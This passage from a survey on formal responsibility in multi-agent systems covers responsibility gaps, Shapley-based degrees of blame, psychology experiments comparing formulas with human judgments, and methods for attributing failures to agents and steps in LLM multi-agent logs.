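Responsibility gaps sometimes disappear when agents act in sequence. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must be represented by a woman and a man in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately from red, white and blue, and none of them match. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible, and the team has a responsibility gap. If the two men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so if neither does, both are responsible and responsibility is diffused.

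Having agents act in sequence does not always help. In the clemency case, a gap remains if either the board or the governor can refuse before the other decides. Sequence also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because an agent that could prevent the harm without seeing the others' moves can still prevent it after seeing some of them.

Jiang and Naumov also give an example where the definition seems to pick the wrong person. A car driver brakes at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hits him. The car driver could have avoided the collision by continuing, while the lorry driver could not have stopped in time even by braking. So the car driver is counterfactually responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. This result depends on starting the model at the yellow light. If the model also included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how far behind to drive,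 he too might have had a strategy to prevent the collision.

### Responsibility for the gap

Shi proves that in a game with two agents, somebody is always responsible for an avoidable outcome, either because they could have prevented it or because they saw to it. With three agents, it is possible that nobody is responsible in either sense. While Beach was seeking clemency, Montana's legislature considered a bill that would let the governor grant it without the board. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible for Beach staying in prison. The board could not have guaranteed that outcome from the start, because the legislature could have taken away its power.

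But the legislature would have been responsible for the *gap*, because it could have passed the bill and left the decision to the governor. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. The state's House of Representatives did approve the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, illustrate the idea with factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. In the two-factory case, the second decides after seeing what the first has done. If the first keeps its pollutant and the second dumps, the second is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If the first dumps, neither is responsible for the dead fish, because the first could not have stopped the second from dumping and the second could no longer save the fish. But the first is responsible for this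 gap in responsibility, because if it had not dumped, someone would have been responsible for any dead fish.

With three factories, there can also be a second gap, in which nobody is responsible for the first. If the first factory dumps, neither it nor the others could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for the dead fish. But the first factory could have prevented this second gap, so it is responsible at the third order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

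We can apply this to the trading halt with A split in two. Suppose the sellers act in the order A1, A2, B, C, each seeing the earlier sales, and all four sell. None of them could have prevented the halt alone. But if A1, A2 or B had not sold, a later seller could have prevented any halt by not selling. These three are therefore responsible for the gap. C is not, because 3 units had already been sold when its turn came. If the order were reversed, A1 would not be responsible, but C would. Higher-order responsibility may therefore depend on who acted last, even when everyone did the same thing.

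It can also be hard to check whether a mechanism has gaps. A computer must confirm that for every harmful combination of acts, there is an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the harm for all later acts by the others. This condition has three alternating quantifiers ("for every", "there is" and "for all"), and Jiang and Naumov show that checking it is Π₃-complete, where the 3 counts the quantifiers. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, and so is checking for both at once. Each higher order of responsibility adds two quantifiers, so checking for a gap at order *d* is Π₂𝑑₊₁-complete.

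These results assume that a short formula describes the mechanism. Given the full game tree, Shi's method takes time proportional to the tree's size times the claim's length. But with 20 agents that each choose between two acts, the tree has more than a million endings.

### Groups and contributions

Another way to deal with a gap is to hold a group responsible. The usual approach is to blame each group that could have prevented the harm and has no unnecessary members. In the original trading case, these groups are A alone and the pair of B and C. After A splits, any two of the four sellers form such a group, so there are six responsible groups, and each seller belongs to three of them.

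This does not establish what any one seller is responsible for. A1 could say that the pair of B and C should have acted, and B could say the same about A1 and A2. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because it can identify individuals.

A weaker definition can also reach individuals. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, consider agents that each carry out a plan, a fixed sequence of actions. They define three kinds of causal responsibility:

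- **Active:** the agent's plan guaranteed an avoidable outcome, whatever the others did.
- **Passive:** the agent could have avoided the outcome if everyone else had acted as they actually did.
- **Contributive:** the agent belonged to a group whose plans guaranteed the outcome, and the plans of the rest of the group did not.

Passive responsibility is the but-for test, and contributive responsibility closely resembles NESS. If three men push a car off a cliff and any two could have done it, none of them is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible. The table applies the definitions to the traders, assuming they act at the same time.

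| Case | Could have prevented the halt whatever others did | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | Nobody | A | A, B and C |
| Halt at 2 units | Nobody | A | Nobody | A, B and C |
| A split in two | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | All four sellers |
| A split, with M added | M | Nobody | M | M and all four sellers |

Parker and colleagues prove that somebody is contributively responsible for every avoidable outcome, so this definition leaves no gaps. Whether there is a gap in the case of the halt therefore depends on what we mean by responsibility. But contributive responsibility is very common, and it does not distinguish A from B in the original case.

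Agents can use these definitions before they act. An agent "anticipates" passive responsibility for a harm if its plan would leave it passively responsible under some combination of the others' plans. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan without this risk, the harm will not happen unless it was inevitable, even if the agents do not communicate.

To be safe in the trading case, each seller would have to sell nothing, because even B's single unit could be decisive if A sold and C did not. Selling nothing would prevent the halt, but also sales that would have been harmless. In other cases, no plan is safe. Ann has to choose a colour without seeing the others' costumes, and whichever she chooses, she might later find that another would have saved the team.

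### Agents that did not know how to prevent it

An agent may have had a strategy to prevent the harm without knowing which one it was. Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, a method that settled a tied council election in Northumberland in 2017. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without seeing which is which. If he loses, the other straw would have made him win, but it seems unfair to hold him responsible for not choosing it.

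Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 that the agent must also have known which strategy would work. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) applies a similar requirement to groups, which must have had a strategy and known what it was. If M had two buttons and did not know which one stopped the sales, it would not be responsible for the halt, and the gap left by splitting A would reappear.

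The requirement also makes it harder to say which mechanisms avoid gaps. An elected dictatorship still avoids them if the dictator knows how to bring about either outcome. But Naumov and Tao found a mechanism without gaps that has no such dictator on some paths. They prove only that on each path of every mechanism without gaps, some agent knows how to guarantee one outcome and has a way to guarantee the other, though it may not know what that way is.

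An agent might be at fault for not knowing, so knowledge cannot be the whole answer. If M's operator never read the manual, M's ignorance of the buttons is a poor excuse for the operator. To capture this, the model has to start earlier, when the operator could still have found out which button worked.

### Alternatives that would have made no difference

Counterfactual responsibility is based on the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. Several of these papers attribute this principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but he stated it in 1969 in order to argue against it. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought he was still responsible.

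The trading case can have the same structure. Suppose a program would have sold 2 units if A had sold none. A could not have prevented the halt, so A is not counterfactually responsible, even though A sold 2 units and the program sold nothing. If the program acts automatically, A is not contributively responsible either, because B's unit is enough to guarantee the halt when either A or the program will sell the other 2.

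This is preemption, which causal models were designed to handle. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, we can hold fixed that the program sold nothing. Without A's sale there would then have been only 2 units, so A's sale is a cause of the halt. Cases like Frankfurt's are therefore a reason not to treat the power to prevent a harm as necessary for all responsibility, but they don't show that this power is irrelevant. Someone designing a safer exchange would still want to know that replacing A alone would not have helped.

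*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game. Some of the model's variables become agents, and their possible values become moves. Under the 2015 definition, the choices of a group with no unnecessary members caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the model prescribes.

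The condition about other agents can change the result. In one of Kerkhove and colleagues' examples, a car's obstacle detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and the distracted human driver avoids a collision. Under the model's equations, if the detector had been off, the assistant would have kept driving and the car would have crashed. The detector is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome. But it could not have guaranteed a crash whatever the other agents did, because the assistant could have braked without a signal. An investigator can use the causal test if they know how the other agents would have responded, but the strategic test is more useful to a designer who cannot rely on those responses.

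### When outcomes depend on chance

Agents often cannot guarantee that a harm will not happen, but they can make it less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash unless at least one stops. The first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it brakes, and the second fails with probability 0.6 if it brakes. Neither brakes, and they crash.

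Mu and Najib divide responsibility using the Shapley value. They define the characteristic function by supposing that the agents in a coalition do what they actually did and everyone else acts to make the harm as unlikely as possible.

| Cars that act as they did | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

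The first car's degree of responsibility is the average of what it adds to each coalition, ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the other 0.12, because that much risk would have remained even if both had braked.

This approach assumes that outsiders do their best to prevent the harm, whereas under counterfactual responsibility, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm even with the others working against it. In the trading case, outsiders would sell nothing, so the shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B could not have prevented the halt alone, but it gets a share because its sale would have mattered in some situations where others held back.

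The assumption may be unrealistic if the other agents would not have cooperated. It also applies regardless of what they were entitled to do. A car with right of way, for example, would still be assumed to brake whenever it was outside the coalition.

Mu and Najib also add degrees of responsibility to a probabilistic version of alternating-time logic. An engineer can then have a computer check, for example, whether a car's responsibility for a crash within two steps stays below 0.3. They prove that this checking is in PSPACE, meaning that its memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The running time can grow much faster, because the program must go through every coalition, though it stores only a running total.

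In the junction example, the first car is more responsible because it was better able to stop, although both cars made the same choice. If the second car had been certain to stop when it braked, its degree would have been 0.6 and the first car's 0.4. Assigning responsibility this way seems fair if the cars' ability to stop differs because of the ice on each road. But if the second car slides because its owner has not replaced worn tyres, the owner's neglect reduces the car's degree from 0.6 to 0.24. To avoid rewarding the neglect, the model should include the decision about the tyres as an earlier move.

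## Comparing formal verdicts with human judgments

Supporters and critics of these methods often appeal to what people would say about a case. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, for example, starts from the idea that someone who voted for the winner seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Since 2010, psychologists have tested such claims by asking people to rate how responsible each member of a team is.

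### The triangle game

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) were the first to test the formula 1/(k + 1), in *Spreading the blame*. Each of 69 participants played in a team with three computer players. They had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, and then saw everyone's answers and whether the team had won. For some participants, the team won if every answer was within 2 of the correct number; for others, if at least one answer was exactly correct; and for the rest, if the four errors added up to no more than 6. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

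Suppose every answer had to be within 2, and the errors were 4, 1, 2 and 3. The team lost, but correcting any one answer would not have changed the result, because two players had missed by too much. Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three ways of predicting the ratings:

| Player's error | Size of the error | But-for test | 10 × 1/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
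| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The degree of responsibility had the highest median correlation with individual participants' ratings, at 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. It was the best predictor for 52 participants, and the size of the error was the best predictor for the other 17.

Chockler writes that the degree of responsibility captures "at a qualitative level" how people allocate responsibility. That is fair for this experiment, but people also assigned more blame to a player who missed by 4 than to one who missed by 3, although both failed to meet the same standard. The formula counts correcting one player's answer as one change, however large the correction. In a second experiment in *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes*, Gerstenberg (2009) asked people to reverse a result by changing the answers as little as possible. They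 saw several small changes as closer to what had happened than one big change. In the trading case, the formula counts removing B and C as two changes and removing A as one, although either option removes 2 units.

The experiment also did not rule out a simpler explanation, because every player had the same role. If two players fail, splitting the blame equally gives each of them 1/2, as the formula does.

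### Players with different roles

To separate the two explanations, *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used a team that wins only if C succeeds, D succeeds, and at least one of A and B succeeds. A and B are substitutes, because either can do the other's job, while A and C are complements, because the team needs both jobs done. In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs preparing two starters, a main course and a dessert. In the second, 61 students in London judged players of a computer game. The table shows how much participants blamed A when the team lost.

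| Who succeeded | 1/(k + 1) | Equal split of blame | First experiment (out of 7) | Second experiment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | Not tested | 6.95 |

People blamed A less when B succeeded. An equal split of blame among those who failed would have raised A's share, since fewer people were left to share it. The formula can explain the drop, because A's failure mattered less once B had succeeded. But the formula also implies that A's blame should rise when C succeeds, and it rose significantly only when D succeeded too.

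The formula failed in another way when all four players failed. Each player's failure was two changes away from being critical, so each should have received the same blame, but people blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people consider how many routes there are to a situation in which a player would have mattered. A would have mattered only if C and D had both succeeded. C would have mattered if D and A had succeeded, or D and B. If the routes take n₁, n₂ and so on changes, their revised formula replaces k with

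N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …).

C has two routes of two changes each, so N is 1 and C's degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A has only one route and stays at 1/3.

In a test of the revised formula, 40 people recruited online rated how much each member of a team was to blame for its failure. The team succeeded only if D and either C or both A and B succeeded. When everyone failed, the formula gave 0.6 for D, 0.5 for C and 1/3 each for A and B. The average blame ratings out of 20 were in a similar order, at 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, 13.00 for A and 13.35 for B. When B succeeded, C's blame fell to 11.87, which fitted neither formula because C's failure was still just one change away from being critical.

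Counting routes would improve the result in the trading example. If 2 units were enough for a halt, 1/(k + 1) would give all three agents a degree of 1/2, even though only A could have halted trading alone. Under the revised formula, A has two routes of one change each, because either B or C could have stayed out. This raises A's degree to 2/3, while B's and C's stay at 1/2.

But the revised formula would not work for committees. In an 11–0 vote, each supporter would have been critical if any five of the other ten had switched sides. There are 252 such groups of five, so N is 5/252 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is about 0.98, compared with 1 in a 6–5 vote. The contrast that the original formula was meant to capture almost disappears. All these experiments used teams of four.

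### How needed someone seemed beforehand

Suppose several bystanders watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, and nobody helps. Each bystander's inaction is a but-for cause of the harm, so 1/(k + 1) assigns each a responsibility of 1, whether there are ten bystanders or one. Yet people tend to feel less responsible when others could also have helped. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain the difference by distinguishing pivotality from criticality. Pivotality is how close the outcome was to depending on what an agent did. Criticality is how needed the agent seemed before anyone acted, which is greater for a lone bystander than for one of ten.

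In the first experiment, 40 people saw several teams and judged how critical player A was in each. Their answers had a correlation of 0.97 with a simple rule, which gives a player 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and otherwise divides 1 equally among the players who could do the same job. The probability that A's performance would be decisive was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.62. If each of three teammates has an even chance of succeeding, that probability is 1/8 both when the team needs all four players and when it needs only one, but people thought A was far more critical when the team needed everyone.

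The same people then saw the teams' results and rated A's responsibility on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". Both quantities mattered:

- **Same criticality, different pivotality.** A's average rating was 48 when A was two changes away from being pivotal and 58 when A was one change away. In two situations where A was already pivotal, it was 82 and 90.
- **Same pivotality, different criticality.** Making A more critical raised the rating from 31 to 54 in one comparison (r = 0.48) and from 25 to 66 in another (r = 0.68).

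Criticality could outweigh pivotality in people's judgments. When all four players failed, people held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough, even though A's failure was a but-for cause only in the second case.

Across all the situations, the degree of responsibility alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a weighted combination of it with criticality correlated at 0.90. The researchers fitted the weights to these same ratings, so the improvement is partly due to the extra flexibility. Combining criticality with the but-for test did almost as well, at 0.89. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticality matters, but weak evidence that people's judgments depend on the number of changes exactly as the formula 1/(k + 1) specifies.

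Criticality and degree of responsibility had the same values in the trading case, so it could not be used to distinguish between them. A halt required A and either B or C, so both quantities were 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C.

Lagnado and colleagues also found that people don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. Several players can each receive a high rating for the same result. In this respect, the ratings resemble degrees of responsibility more than Shapley values.

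### When someone breaks a rule

In a story from a 2008 paper by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Both acts were but-for causes of the problem, but people tend to say that the professor caused it. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people are less inclined to say the professor caused it if professors are allowed to take pens too. The rule matters more than what usually happens. In a version where professors always took pens and assistants never did, people still tended to pick the professor.

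When one person breaks a rule, another person can also seem less of a cause. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with an 1870 court case about a man who sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court decided that, because of their negligence, the seller was not the cause of the injury.

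In the first experiment, 60 people read about a couple, Sue and Bill, who each acquired one of a pair of bookends. Sue's actions were the same in both versions of the story, but Bill either bought his bookend or stole it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sue had caused the couple to own the pair. The average was 4.40 when Bill had bought his bookend and 3.37 when he had stolen it, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation.

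The effect depends on whether both acts are necessary. Kominsky and colleagues told 240 people that Billy and Suzy had set off a motion detector by entering a room. Suzy was always supposed to be there, but in some versions Billy was not. The detector needed two people in some versions and only one in others. Icard and colleagues later asked about Billy, using this story and three similar ones, and analysed the answers of 426 people. In the table, the ratings of Suzy come from the earlier study and those of Billy from the later one. The last two columns give scores from a formula that Icard and colleagues proposed.

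| Structure and person rated | Rating, Billy allowed | Rating, Billy forbidden | Score, Billy allowed | Score, Billy forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: Billy | 3.37 | 5.61 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Both needed: Suzy | 4.11 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Either enough: Billy | 4.18 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Either enough: Suzy | 4.62 | 4.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Surprisingly, the third row shows that when the outcome was overdetermined, breaking the rule made Billy seem *less* of a cause. This decrease was about half a standard deviation, while the increase when both people were needed was more than one. Unlikely events produced the same pattern. In an experiment with 370 people, making an event unlikely raised its rating from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed, but lowered it from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough.

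Icard and colleagues explain these results by what people imagine. Let p be the probability that someone thinking about the case imagines the agent acting, and q the probability that they imagine the other agent acting. If they imagine the agent acting, they ask whether that would be enough for the outcome. If they imagine the agent not acting, they ask whether its act was necessary. The strength of the cause is then

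- 1 − p + pq if both acts are needed, and
- p if either act is enough.

A rule against an act lowers the probability assigned to it, because people more readily imagine the agent obeying the rule. The scores in the table use illustrative probabilities of 0.5 for an allowed act and 0.1 for a forbidden one.

The scores change in the same direction as the ratings in the first three rows, and in the fourth neither changes much. But the formula does less well at comparing the two structures. If both people are allowed in the room and p equals q, an act can never score lower when both are needed than when either is enough. Yet the ratings for both Billy and Suzy were lower when both were needed. The formula therefore explains the effect of breaking a rule better than causal ratings in general.

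Suppose a rule had banned B from selling. Given A's 2 units, either B's unit or C's was enough to halt trading, so these results suggest that people would rate B as less of a cause than if its sale had been legal. If the halt had needed 4 units, the ban would have led people to rate B as more of a cause. The degree of responsibility doesn't explain this reversal, because it is the same with or without the ban. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of normality doesn't obviously explain it either, because a situation in which B obeys the ban is more normal, and that should make B's sale easier to count as a cause.

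### Does blame distort causal judgment?

The psychologist Mark Alicke offers another explanation for cases like the professor's. In his theory of culpable control, people who already want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Other psychologists have added that people may play down the role of anyone they want to excuse, which could explain why Sue seems less of a cause when Bill is a thief.

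Kominsky and colleagues tested this with outcomes that nobody would need to excuse. In one experiment, 120 people read that Billy and Suzy had used a central computer at the same time, which unexpectedly deleted some emails. When the emails contained dangerous viruses, participants thought the result was very good, but Suzy's causal rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if Billy had broken the rules. In another experiment, where nobody did anything wrong, a player needed both a coin flip and a dice roll to win a game. The coin flip's causal rating was 5.19 when the dice roll was likely to succeed and 2.88 when it was unlikely to.

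The reversed effect is even harder to explain by blame. If people exaggerated Billy's causal role because they wanted to blame him, his breaking the rule should have raised his rating whether or not it took two people to set off the detector.

Blame may still affect causal judgments. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like giving a wrongdoer credit. They accept that both processes may operate. In the bookend experiment, moral judgment also seemed to spread to the outcome, which was owning a matching pair. Participants rated its goodness 5.70 out of 7 on average if Bill had bought his bookend, but 2.93 if he had stolen it.

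### Effort, and what language models judge

In four experiments with 717 people, judgments of responsibility depended both on how much effort each contributor had made and on whether more or less effort would have changed the result. Effort differs from contribution, since a strong person using half their strength may contribute more force to a shared task than a weak person using all of theirs. Neither the but-for test nor 1/(k + 1) includes effort unless the modeller adds a variable for it.

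In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models mostly assigned responsibility by force, or how much each agent actually contributed, whereas people considered both actual and counterfactual effort. A model that judged the trading halt by force would presumably give A half of the responsibility because A sold half the units, whatever the threshold was. These models are several generations old, so the result may not apply to current ones. But anyone who uses a language model to predict how a jury would react should first compare its answers with people's.

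People's answers may also depend on what they are asked to decide. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked 360 people to give bonuses, using scenarios that earlier researchers had used to ask about responsibility. They concluded that rewards depend on how willing the recipients are to make an effort. Someone can deserve a bonus for trying hard even if the effort made little difference.

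Psychologists have also begun to study replaceability, or how easily another agent could have made the same contribution. A causal model can represent this by including the possible replacements, such as the program that would have sold if A had not.

### What a mismatch means

A disagreement between a formula and people's ratings could mean that the formula is wrong, that people are biased, or that the two measure different things.

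Disagreement with human judgments counts against a formula if its supporters justify it by appealing to intuition. Chockler and Halpern appealed to people's reactions to elections, so they can't dismiss the finding that people blame C and D more than A and B when all four fail. The reply that people sometimes make mistakes is weak here, because the pattern appeared in all three of Zultan and colleagues' experiments and has a sensible explanation. The bystander case is less clear, because criticality concerns what an agent could have known beforehand and so may belong in a measure of blame rather than causal responsibility.

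Bias is a better explanation when the factor that changed people's ratings cannot affect the correct answer to the question. There would have been no pair without Sue's bookend, whether or not Bill was a thief, so a juror who said that Bill's theft made her purchase unnecessary for the outcome would be mistaken.

Participants rated their agreement that Sue "caused" the outcome, and some psychologists think that people take such questions to be partly about who is accountable. A modern court would decide causation and accountability separately. It could accept that the gunpowder seller was a but-for cause of the child's injury and still decide that the mother and aunt's negligence should relieve him of liability.

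Lagnado and colleagues describe a real case in which the answers clearly differ. Three police marksmen in London shot a barrister who had aimed a shotgun at police, and he died of three wounds, any of which could have killed him. Each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/3, while the barrister's is 1 because the marksmen would not have fired if he had not aimed the gun. The inquest found that all the shots were lawful. This doesn't contradict the 1/3, because the inquest was deciding whether the marksmen had used reasonable force.

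Researchers could test whether people who disagree with a formal verdict are biased or are answering a different question. They could ask the same people whether the harm would have happened without the act, how much the act mattered, and who should pay. If people changed only their last answer when the act broke a rule, they would be distinguishing causation from accountability. If they also changed their first answer, they would be making a factual error.

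People's judgments also depend on how much they know about how a harm came about. Participants in these experiments usually knew exactly how individual acts combined to produce the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suspect that people who don't know how the acts combine start by judging each player's own performance, and think more about counterfactuals as they learn the rule. An investor who saw only the sales records might therefore blame A for half of the halt, and change that judgment after learning that trading stops at 3 units.

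## Finding the responsible agent and step in AI system logs

An engineer debugging a team of AI agents usually has a wrong answer and a log of what each agent wrote and did. The agents are typically language models with different jobs, such as planning, browsing the web or writing code. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made the system fail. Engineers have mostly done this by reading the logs, which is slow, and since 2025 researchers have been trying to get language models to do it.

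### The decisive step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They consider systems in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. The action at step t is a decisive error if

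Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one is the decisive step, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

This looks like the but-for test applied to one action in a log, except for the rule about the earliest step. Suppose the three traders sell in the order B, A, C, and that correcting a sale means replacing it with no sale.

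| Units needed for a halt | But-for causes | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | A | A's sale |
| 4 | A, B and C | B's sale, because it came first |

No step is decisive when the threshold is 2. When it is 4, B is responsible only because of the order of the steps.

The result also depends on how the later steps adjust. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps adjust "to ensure correctness". If this means that every later agent also acts correctly, then correcting B's sale would stop A and C from selling too. B's sale would then be the decisive step even with a threshold of 3, where it is not a but-for cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run unfold from the corrected step, which keeps the definition close to the but-for test.

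### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic questions for AI assistants. In 126 of the runs, which researchers call the "algorithm-generated" subset, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for the particular question. These logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs, the "hand-crafted" subset, came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed by hand. These logs have 5 to 130 steps.

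Three experts labelled the logs. They spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

The guidelines told the experts to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and then choose one of that agent's steps. That step can differ from the one picked by the formal definition, which is the earliest decisive step, whichever agent took it. The experts judged what a correction would have achieved by reading the log rather than rerunning the system, so their labels are informed opinions about what would have happened.

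Researchers score a method by its agent accuracy, the percentage of logs for which it identifies the labelled agent, and its step accuracy, the percentage for which it identifies exactly the labelled step.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive step. Suppose a log has ten steps and the mistake is at step 6.

- **All at once.** The model reads all ten steps and names an agent and a step.
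- **Step by step.** The model reads step 1 and decides whether it contains an error, then reads steps 1 and 2 and judges step 2, and so on. It stops at the first error it notices. To get to step 6, it has to read 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 steps' worth of text.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, discards the other half and repeats. It needs four decisions to get to step 6, but if the first is wrong it can't recover.

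The table shows the first results, from 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it also had the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

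Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for naming the responsible agent, but on short logs it was less accurate than guessing for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues think this is because judging an agent takes a broad view of the run, while language models struggle to pick out one detail from a long text. The step-by-step method can go wrong because the first error it finds may be one that a later agent corrected. On the longest logs, all three methods' accuracy in naming the step fell almost to zero.

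Combining two methods raised step accuracy on long logs slightly, to 12.3%. The model first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, which used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across the long logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. That could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

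### Following an error through the log

One mistake can show up at many steps. Suppose a browsing agent reports the wrong date at step 3, a coding agent uses the date in a calculation at step 6, and a planner gives the result as the final answer at step 9. All three steps look wrong, but only step 3 introduced the error.

Liao and colleagues try to separate the source of an error from its effects. Their method links each step to the later steps that used its information. It starts from the wrong answer at step 9 and follows the links back to steps 6 and 3. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where the error began, where it spread and whether anyone corrected it. The method also searches for loops, in which agents keep repeating something that isn't working. Each search produces at most two suspects, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made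 the run succeed.

With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answers, this method achieved a step accuracy of 50.0% on short logs and 32.8% on long ones. In the same comparison, reading the whole log at once achieved 15.9% and 5.2%. When the method did not trace how errors spread, its step accuracy on long logs fell to 1.7%.

The method did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, so its instructions may suit GPT-4o particularly well. It also includes rules about who is responsible in common situations, such as when one agent writes a bad plan and another carries it out. If these rules match the experts' habits, the method could score well without being better at finding causes.

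*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph of dependencies, but then estimates the effect of each correction. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole log. To score step 6, the method compares two simulated runs, one with steps 1 to 5 corrected and one with steps 1 to 6 corrected. The score is how much closer the second run gets to the right answer. This is like calculating a Shapley value from only one order of corrections, so if either of two corrections would have been enough, the earlier step gets all the credit.

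Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, multiply each agent's Shapley value by how much the result would have improved if that agent had performed normally. In the trading case, A would score 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. B and C would each lose their 1/6 share, scoring 1/6 × 0 = 0, because neither is a but-for cause.

### Trained tracers

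Another approach is to train a model specifically for failure attribution. This takes many labelled logs, and experts can't label thousands of them at 27 minutes each. The developers of one such model, AgenTracer, instead produced labels by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting faults, according to Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) in *ASCon*. If developers plant a fault at step 4 and the run then fails, they can use step 4 as the label without reading the log.

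Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, ASCon, on 3,208 logs from AgenTracer's collection. For each step, it combines information about what came before and after and how the same agent behaved elsewhere. It found the right step in 63.3% of 790 test logs from the same collection, but in only 20.1% of the Who&When logs, probably because it had learned patterns specific to its training data.

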